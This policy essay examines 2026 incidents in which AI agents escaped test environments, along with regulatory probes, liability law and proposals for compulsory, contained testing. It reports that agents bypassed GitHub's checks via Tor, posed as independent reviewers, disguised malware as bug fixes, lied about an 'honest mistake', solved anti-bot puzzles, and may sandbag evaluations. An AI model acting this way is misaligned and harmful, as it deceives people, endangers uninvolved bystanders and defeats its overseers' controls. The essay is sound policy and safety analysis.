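Reports in October that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, also covered in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), may have been too strong. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a Commission spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January.

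KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which of them had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory is promising because it concerns the developer's duty to manage risks from developing a model, so the Act's exemption for research might not apply.

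In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any other federal body. It began its inquiry in the summer, and a spokesperson has confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi reports that the FTC sent the demands on 14 October and that each runs to more than 50 pages. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC plans to question executives and later send demands to third-party AI organisations, which could extend the inquiry to outside testers.

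To act on the incidents, the FTC has to treat them as violations of consumer law. It can call a practice unfair if the practice causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It has used this power against companies that failed to protect their customers' data, but the agents often attacked systems whose owners were not the developer's customers. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair practices. It normally obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates that order.

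According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks. As reported, his rule would apply even to a careful developer, and the FTC could not create it without Congress. By early December, the FTC did not appear to have filed a case from this inquiry.

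Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI in September, and a group of House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their incident logs. A Senate committee can compel testimony and documents, but it can't fine a company or compensate a victim. The House Democrats, who were in the minority, could only request the logs. Neither effort appears to have led to published findings by early December.

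An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and a parliamentary hearing later examined the break-in. OpenAI says the agent was in training or under evaluation, but not in a hacking test. The public did not learn of the break-in until the end of September. The police had not opened an investigation when they gave evidence. The government has since promised mandatory reporting, but OpenAI appears to have faced no penalty as of early December.

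### When the government ran the test

AISI designed and ran its own evaluation, so it made the decisions that Irregular and the developers made in the other cases. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
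|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About 8 per cent of AISI's runs went wrong. This rate cannot be compared with the one from Anthropic's July review, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts. AISI also says that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

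That agent, a copy of Mythos 5, first tried the permitted routes and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says it then concluded that its target took software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and went looking for the source. Coincidental matches in keywords and domain records led it to two real developers who had nothing to do with the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It used Tor, an anonymity network, to get round GitHub's sign-up checks, then proposed a change that hid malware in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. From a second account, it posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code.

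When another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, the agent called it an "honest mistake" and replaced it with new malware while claiming to have fixed the problem. The project's maintainer rejected the change. In a separate run, an agent left its GitHub login details in public for other agents taking the same test, and later agents used them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six internet services, solved four puzzles meant to keep bots out, and put a malicious server online. Its attack failed only because the server used a port that no ordinary system would contact.

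AISI's general security monitoring detected the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI told GitHub, contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August. It has found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

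AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence and partly to its own choices. Some prompts mistakenly barred agents from a network they needed for the intended solution, and in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this error, the agent tried to attack it anyway. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. It had accepted the risk of an open connection when testing earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

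Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but said that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said more bluntly, "You just don't test without monitoring." His criticism is hard to answer. AISI could also have limited the connection, as it already did in its other evaluations. Still, it noticed the problem itself and published within a week, which is better than most of the developers did.

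OpenAI replied that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic said that they did not reflect its production models and that the normal layers of protection were off, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. AISI agrees with both companies. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from the public versions, but it doesn't excuse the test, because malware can harm the maintainer who receives it whether or not the model that sent it was on sale. The developers also let AISI switch off their classifiers, and they use similar settings themselves.

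AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. AISI rewrote the summary of past events given to Mythos 5 to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked as often as before. Newer models behaved much better. Anthropic thinks improved training may be part of the reason, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognised the test. AISI has decided to cut internet access in capture-the-flag evaluations, which should protect bystanders whichever explanation is right.

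No AI regulator supervises AISI. It answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. As AI minister, Narayan (2026) included AISI's incident in *Artificial intelligence update*, his report to the Commons on the summer's events. In October AISI gave evidence to a new Commons inquiry whose scope includes safety testing and incident reporting, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). METR is also to review the incident independently. But when Scientific American asked to speak to AISI's staff in August, AISI declined, and the government did not make them available.

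### Who would pay for harm by a public tester?

Until 1947, people generally could not sue the Crown, the legal term for the British state, for a civil wrong. The Crown Proceedings Act of that year made it liable for the wrongs of its servants and agents as if it were a private person. AISI is part of a government department, so a victim would sue the department, and taxpayers would pay. The victim would have to show that a human working for the Crown was at fault, because an AI model is not an agent in this legal sense.

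Like anyone else, British public bodies owe people a duty not to injure them by their own acts. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in 2018, in a case about an elderly woman whom police officers knocked over while arresting a suspected drug dealer. AISI started its agents, so it could not claim that it had merely failed to protect people from someone else. But a negligence claim requires damage, and English courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss. A maintainer who lost only the time spent rejecting the malicious code would probably get nothing.

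An American victim would find it difficult to sue Britain in an American court. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a Maryland man who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. Foreign states are immune from such claims unless the whole wrong took place in the United States, and the court held that part of it had happened abroad. The same rule would apply to an agent that AISI launched in Britain.

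If CAISI, the federal testing body, caused the harm, the victim would rely on the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. It lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable, but with a large exception for "discretionary functions". Under Supreme Court decisions from 1988 and 1991, the exception applies if no binding rule prescribed what the official must do and the choice was of a kind that involves weighing social, economic or political policy. The claim then fails even if the official chose badly.

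| Hypothetical mistake at CAISI | Would the exception protect the government? |
|---|---|
| A manager weighs realism against risk and allows internet access | Probably, even if the decision was careless |
| Binding rules require a closed network and an engineer leaves it open | Probably not |
| An engineer mistypes a firewall setting that no rule covers | Uncertain, though this hardly looks like a policy decision |

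In the 1988 case, a baby caught polio from a vaccine. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its own rules required, and the Court let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a binding rule. The awkward result for AI tests is that an agency with strict containment rules can lose its immunity by breaking them, while an agency without such rules is more likely to keep it.

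Even when the exception doesn't apply, the Act doesn't allow strict liability. The Supreme Court decided this in 1972 in a case about damage from a military aircraft's sonic boom. The Act also excludes injuries suffered abroad, so it would not help a French company whose server CAISI's agent attacked. If CAISI hired an independent contractor to run the test, the victim would normally have to sue the contractor for the contractor's negligence.

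### If the state orders the test

A developer that ran a dangerous test because the government told it to might claim part of the government's protection. The leading American case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after crashing off Virginia because he could not get out. His father argued that the manufacturer had designed the escape hatch badly, since it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut.

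The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger that it knew about and the government did not. The Court reasoned that choosing the design was often a discretionary function, and that contractors who had to pay for the government's choices would charge the government more.

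Suppose a federal agency hired a developer to test a model and specified open internet access and no classifiers. The developer could argue for the *Boyle* defence if it followed the specification and disclosed that its agents had previously attacked their test environment. It could not if it had concealed those attacks, or if the agent escaped through a connection the agency had not asked for.

The defence might not extend to AI tests. *Boyle* concerned equipment rather than services such as testing, though some courts have applied the defence to services. The federal appeals court that covers California has limited it to military equipment, but another federal appeals court has applied it to an ambulance. A developer that tests under a general law rather than a government contract would also struggle to argue that it is a government contractor.

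The defence protects the contractor without making the government pay. If the discretionary-function exception also protected the agency, a bystander could lose against both, even though the state chose the dangerous setting and would in fairness deserve much of the blame. The state is much less to blame if it orders a test but leaves the set-up to the developer, as Article 55 largely does. Such an order is not a reasonably precise specification, so *Boyle* would not protect the developer.

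## Should the tests be compulsory?

Safety tests should probably be compulsory for the most capable models, because a developer that never looks for a dangerous ability is unlikely to find it in time to protect anyone from it. But a duty to test would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because the companies involved were already testing voluntarily. Tests also cannot prove that a model is safe. A law requiring them is therefore worth having only if it also keeps agents away from bystanders and limits what a developer can claim after a good result. Congress did not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026.

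### Why supporters want a mandate

Before release, outsiders can't learn what a model can do unless the developer tests it or lets them test it. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, argues that even developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". A duty to publish results or be audited is a poor substitute for compulsory testing if the company has no results to show.

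Nat Purser works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers. She says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (quoted in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

The second argument for compulsory tests is that competition discourages thorough testing. A company that spends two months on tests may lose customers to a rival that spends two days, while most of the benefit of its caution goes to people outside the company. If the law made every company test, none would be at a disadvantage for doing so. However, the leading developers already test their models, so competition seems to have shortened the tests without ending them. Irregular's runs, for example, usually take two or three days. Requiring these companies only to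 run "a test" would therefore change little, but a minimum standard might change a good deal.

Supporters also point out that companies can withdraw voluntary promises or fail to carry them out fully. Of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments, eight had published no safety policy by December 2025. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so the public could not tell what the White House was asking of developers. The companies that signed the September accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord provides no penalty for missing that date.

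Finally, agents can cause harm before release. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. OpenAI was still training and evaluating an agent when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal. A test just before release would come too late to prevent such cases, which is a good argument for testing a model before staff give it wide access to tools. But much of the harm before release in 2026 came from tests, so the argument supports a duty to test safely at least as strongly as a duty to test.

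### What opponents say

After 2026, the obvious objection to compulsory tests is that the tests themselves can be dangerous. In its July review, Anthropic found about 1 affected run in 23,500. At that rate, a mandate that led to 100,000 extra runs in similar environments would add about four affected runs. The rate might be higher at companies with no experience of cyber evaluations.

But that rate came from environments with a connection that should have been closed, and most evaluations do not need such a connection. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on these models, already said that evaluations should be "safe to perform". Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal would go further and require high-risk systems to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*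 (2026). Her plan is not yet a bill, and AISI's mistakes show that government testers can lose control of agents too. The hazard justifies attaching conditions to a mandate, but it is a weak reason to reject one.

Test methods also go out of date quickly. If a law had named Cybench, the set of challenges that Anthropic was using in early 2025, developers would now be spending money on a test from which they learn very little. The usual solution is to specify in law what the tests must find out and let a regulator choose the method, or to require "state of the art" tests, as the EU does. Either approach leaves companies less certain about what they must do. Senator Rand Paul made a related complaint in September when he blocked a bill requiring AI "kill switches". He asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks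 AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

A regulator that revised its methods every year would deal with both problems, but it would need expert staff and money. The federal testing centre, CAISI, which the administration recently renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on AI systems. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries people who want the centre to be independent. Congress would have to fix these weaknesses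 before it could sensibly ask the centre to vet every frontier model.

The cost of compulsory tests would also fall hardest on small developers. If a serious programme of tests costs $2 million, it adds 2 per cent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but 40 per cent to the cost of one that took $5 million. Large developers can afford this, and may even welcome a rule that keeps smaller rivals out. Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, sets duties according to the developer's size. But a cheap model that can break into a hospital's computers is no less dangerous because its developer is small. A better rule than an exemption based on size alone would require a short, inexpensive screening test for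 a wider group of models, and the full evaluation only for those that do well on it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of a "lowest common denominator regulatory standard" that companies meet and never exceed, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He was talking about shutdown powers, but the warning also applies to tests. The warning holds only if companies now compete on safety and would stop if the law set a minimum. Some do compete on it, but they would still be free to exceed a minimum, and the rushed tests of 2026 suggest that competition to be careful is not strong. *Declare and Justify* offers a partial remedy, which is to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind each evaluation. A company could still treat this as a formality, but it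 would find it harder to hide how little it had tested.

### What a failed attack proves

The most serious objection is that a good result does not prove safety. If an agent breaks into a network, the tester knows that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or it may have had too few tokens, poor tools or bad luck. It may even have held back on purpose.

When a model fails a test, that is evidence that it lacks the ability being tested, and the evidence is stronger if the test was likely to find the ability. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model can break into a well-defended company network. The test would reveal that ability nine times out of ten if the model had it, and would never report an ability that wasn't there. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 9 per cent. If the testers had only two days and a small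 token budget, the test might reveal the ability just four times out of ten, and a failure would lower the chance only to about 38 per cent. In either case the company could truthfully report that its model had "failed to breach the network", and a regulator who saw only that sentence could not tell which test had been run.

Repeating a test makes the tester less likely to miss a rare success by chance. If a model succeeds once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who makes 10,000 can expect about ten. But if the agent is tested without a tool that the criminal has, it will fail for the same reason every time, and more runs will only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

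Deliberate underperformance is even harder to correct for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that a system is safe, notes that systems may strategically change their behaviour to pass evaluations. It suggests that developers may increasingly need evidence from inside the model.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined how far this problem affects 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments, four of them included for comparison. For each, they compared the access to a model that its safety claims seem to require with the access that outside evaluators usually get. In all seven cases they discuss most closely, evaluators had too little access to check every claim. They judged that better access could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but that the tools evaluators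 now use at scale could not close it for California's SB 53. The grades depend on how they read each text, so the distinction between gaps that better access could close and gaps that current tools could not is more useful than the individual grades.

Showing that a model has a property is different from showing that it lacks one. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a model has an ability, and often adequate to establish narrow limits on what it can do, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective throughout the test produces the same record as a model that never had one.

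The researchers recommend adding evidence from the model's internal workings to existing voluntary arrangements. This evidence could come from linear probes, which are simple detectors trained on the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But outside evaluators seldom have the access this requires, and the researchers accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own. They also recommend that legal texts limit how much weight tests of behaviour can carry.

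*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails an evaluation for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be no help to a novice trying to make a weapon. Righetti is right about tests that are easier than the real task. If a model performs as well as it can and still can't answer textbook questions, it almost certainly can't plan a biological attack. But frontier models pass many easy tests, so testers have to use harder ones, where failure is weaker evidence of safety.

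Compulsory testing can be justified despite these limits. A test that finds a dangerous ability gives the developer good reason to strengthen its safeguards, and a mandate makes such a discovery more likely. But because of the limits, the law should not let a developer use a test that finds nothing as protection from liability, or as the only reason to weaken controls. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety argument built on this principle. The model in its example might deliberately underperform, so the controls do not depend on measured capability. They inspect the code that the agent produces and rely on physical safeguards that work however capable the agent is.

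The limits of testing matter more if the law makes a good result a condition of release. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and so wants tests that would convince them. Miotti and Wasil, also discussed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would make the developer provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries often must. Tests alone can't meet that standard for the most serious risks, so a developer would also have to show that its controls would hold if the tests had missed something. Because some failures appear only in ordinary use, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers would need to keep testing after release.

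### Compulsory attacks on banks and nuclear plants

Two industries, one of which is finance, already have to undergo attack exercises. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulators select banks and other financial firms for threat-led penetration tests. Testers study who might attack the firm and then imitate those attackers. Each selected firm must normally be tested at least every three years, on the live systems that support its critical services.

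DORA has rules to limit the danger of live tests. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and a small team inside the firm knows about it and can suspend it. The testers must have suitable expertise and carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Most firms may use their own staff if the regulator approves, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders. The firm must control the risks to its data, its services and the companies it deals with. It remains fully responsible for complying with the rules even when its IT suppliers take part.

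The known risks of these tests include crashed systems and lost or exposed data. No DORA test appears to have brought down a bank, but firms and regulators keep the reports confidential, so the public record is weak evidence that the tests are safe. Published anonymous summaries from CBEST, Britain's older programme, describe many basic faults, such as weak passwords and outdated software, that a firm should be able to find without an elaborate exercise.

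American nuclear power plants must undergo force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team stages an armed attack and tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. A 2005 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate each plant this way at least every three years. The participants use laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and a second group of guards protects the plant during the exercise. If the attackers expose a serious weakness, the plant must promptly fix it or add temporary protection. No exercise is known to have caused a release of radiation.

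In the 1990s, an earlier version of these exercises found significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. The NRC now reports that plants usually defend themselves successfully, though it withholds the details. That may reflect better security, better preparation for the exercise, or both. In 2003, Congress's auditors found that plants knew about the tests long in advance and used more guards during them than they normally had on duty.

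A government report on the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, which is outside the NRC's programme but runs similar exercises, is worse for supporters of mandates. In 2004, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that two guard supervisors had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a test the previous year. Guards also described cheating since the 1980s, including tampering with the laser equipment so that a guard who had been "shot" could carry on. Compulsory tests can plainly be rigged so that they no longer measure security. The tests at the power plants also raised concerns about independence. In 2004, the industry hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the plants, to provide the mock attackers.

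DORA and the nuclear exercises are evidence that a state can require dangerous tests and manage the danger reasonably well. But tests of AI agents can put people at risk without their consent. A bank that attacks its own live systems mainly risks its own property, and it can involve its suppliers in the planning beforehand. An AI agent that gets onto the open internet may attack someone who has never heard of the test. DORA's use of live systems is therefore not a precedent for connecting an agent to other people's systems.

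The bank exercises test the defender, while a cyber evaluation of an AI model tests the attacker. A bank that discovers a weak password can change it the same day, but a developer can't simply remove its model's hacking skill. The human attackers at a bank know whom they work for and can stop when told to. They also attack each firm only once in several years, while an AI test can be run thousands of times in a weekend. The more useful precedents for AI tests are the insurance, the team with power to suspend the test and the outside testers that the largest banks must use.

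### What Congress and the White House have proposed

The oldest of the main proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closest to a direct mandate. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme at the Energy Department, including adversarial tests, and require developers of the largest models to take part before release. A company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Solender (2026) reported a year later, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, but they do not appear to have got one by early December.

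Senate leaders discussed a different approach that September. Developers would have a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The power to test would be discretionary, so some developers might never face a compulsory test. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* adds that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that in November Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

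The AI Kill Switch Act would not require developers to test what their models can do. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside red-team exercises "or other structured testing" and only systems offered to others. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, because that attack began in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model.

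Three proposals that go further had been put forward by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before either internal or external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model but rely on independent organisations to check it. The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, and would set no binding federal safety standards.

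The SAFE draft fits the events of 2026 best, because it applies before release. Its weakness is delay. Hashim and colleagues note that although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures would take 18 months to start. A government evaluator inside the company would also need the same containment as any other tester, because its tests could go wrong too.

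The White House's written policy differs from what some reports describe. President Trump's June order created a 30-day review before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and that the order gives officials no power to block a launch. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, while a White House official denied giving approvals, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already need something like a licence, but there are no published criteria and no clear way to appeal.

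The president's Super Intelligence Force may recommend more. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said that developers must test their products before release and that the government will not simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

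OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control. This weakens the claim that the whole industry opposes mandatory rules, although OpenAI could afford tests that might ruin a smaller rival. Whether its call led to compulsory tests would depend on what Congress wrote into law.

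| Proposal | Would it compel a test? | Who would run it? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Yes, for the largest models | A programme at the Energy Department | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Senate duty of care | Only if officials chose to test | Government auditors | Under discussion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Nobody | In a House committee |
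| SAFE AI Act | Yes, before internal or external use | Government evaluators | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, as part of licensing | Independent organisations | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Independent organisations | Under revision, not passed |
| White House review | No, at least on paper | Federal agencies | Operating by agreement |
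| OpenAI's call for national rules | Not by itself | Left to Congress | A company's position |

Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That makes a vote more likely, but Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. A mandate will therefore probably need substantial Republican support unless Trump changes his mind.

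### Four ways to write the law

Legislators could require these tests of every developer, require them only above a threshold, leave them voluntary, or forbid the riskiest forms. Requiring them of every developer would catch a dangerous model from an unexpected source, but the likely benefit doesn't justify the drawbacks. A university group with a small translation model would have to pay for a cyber evaluation that nobody needs, and people who have never contained an agent would run many tests.

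A threshold avoids most of this waste if it measures the right thing. The Kill Switch Act applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The revenue condition would be a mistake in a testing mandate, because a new model has earned nothing when its developer most needs to test it. The amount of computing used in training is a better starting point because developers know it early. Regulators could then use the short screening test to add smaller models with worrying skills and exempt larger models without them.

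Voluntary testing has worked better than critics sometimes admit. The leading developers already test their agents and pay outsiders to help. The case for leaving tests voluntary is weakest for a company that nobody is watching, such as a new developer that is short of money and whose investors want a release this month. Voluntary testing also lets developers decide how thoroughly to test, even though they most want a reassuring result.

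The fourth option, which could be added to any of the others, is a law forbidding tests that combine weakened safeguards, open internet access and no purpose-built live monitoring. Such a ban would have applied to AISI's July test. It would have helped less in the Irregular cases, where the companies say they did not intend the connection to be open. They would have broken the rule without knowing it, unless the law also required someone to check the connection. Tests would lose some realism, though AISI has already decided that capture-the-flag evaluations can be run without internet access.

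Some politicians would rather ban the models than the tests. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence, which the Act defines partly by the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. But enforcing such a ban would require a cyber evaluation to find out whether a model had that ability.

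The second and fourth options work best together. Developers above the threshold would have to test for dangerous abilities both before wide internal use and before release, and no tester could leave an agent on the open internet without safeguards or supervision. The large developers involved in the 2026 incidents were already testing, so the ban would change more for them than the testing requirement would.

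## What rules would make testers careful?

Requiring test networks to be closed by default would probably have prevented more of the 2026 break-ins than any other rule, and most testers could comply cheaply. Reporting, registration, embedded evaluators and insurance would mainly help ensure that they did. Legal protection for testers is compatible with all of these measures, as long as bystanders can still claim compensation.

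### Closing the network

On a default-deny network, a firewall blocks every connection except those to destinations that somebody has listed. If an engineer forgets a setting, the test will probably fail to work rather than let the agent onto the open internet. The tester pays for the set-up and will normally pass the cost on to the developer. The table compares this with three other containment measures.

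| Measure | What it would have changed in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny network | No break-ins from Irregular's environments, and probably no attacks from AISI's | An agent may misuse a permitted destination or break the software that enforces the list |
| Check of target names before each run | Fewer attacks on the company with the matching domain | An agent on an open network can choose another target |
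| Live monitoring | Shorter intrusions | An attack on the simulated target looks much like an attack on a stranger |
| Stop conditions | An end to OpenAI's June run | Staff may make exceptions under pressure |

The list of permitted destinations needs care. If AISI had let its agents reach GitHub only to download software, the agent that posted malware there could still have done so unless the firewall also blocked uploads. Checking site names also has limits. According to Irregular, one model ended up on a different site with a somewhat similar name, where it found passwords that someone had posted publicly.

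How much monitoring helps depends on what staff do with an alert. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that experts saw major gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and security, but OpenAI did receive an alert in June and let the run continue. With a written stop condition, such as "end the run if an agent reaches any machine outside the list", the on-call team would not have had that choice.

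Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people in charge of them, and that years-old security standards would have prevented them. In his view, it makes no difference to safety whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Such standards do exist. In its catalogue of security controls, for example, NIST has long told federal agencies to block network traffic by default and allow exceptions.

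Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, is much less confident. She writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like the Hugging Face attack, and that the world's best engineers still don't know how to prevent one. The firm Luta Security compares frontier AI to radium when people handled it with bare hands because nobody yet knew how to contain it.

Thallam is right about the Irregular cases, where the connection was open, but only partly right about Hugging Face, where the agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Still, old standards also assume that software has unknown flaws, which is why they call for several layers of defence. OpenAI could also have stopped relying on a product its agents had already taken over once, without any new science. If developers did expect such an attack, as Toner says, they had reason to prepare for it.

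His argument may not hold for long, though. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but warns that this may change as models become stronger. Better training may help a little, but not enough to justify leaving a connection open. According to Khaleej Times' *Governments warned* (2026), Anthropic's Siren study in November tested agents in deliberately weakened environments. Recent models still went outside their boundaries, but they misused what they found there much less than older models did.

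Since August, several organisations have written new rules. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes stricter isolation and continuous monitoring at OpenAI. Anthropic has given its outside testers a list of practices, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October. Irregular has promised an open white paper on best practices, including when a test should have internet access. These measures are useful, but a company can drop its own rules when a launch date approaches. A legislature could make the simplest rules binding and leave the details to a regulator, which can revise them as agents improve.

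### Warning the bystander

A duty to notify the owner of an affected system can limit the damage from a break-in, though it doesn't prevent one. Luta Security wants this notice to be mandatory, and Darden School of Business's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the attack.

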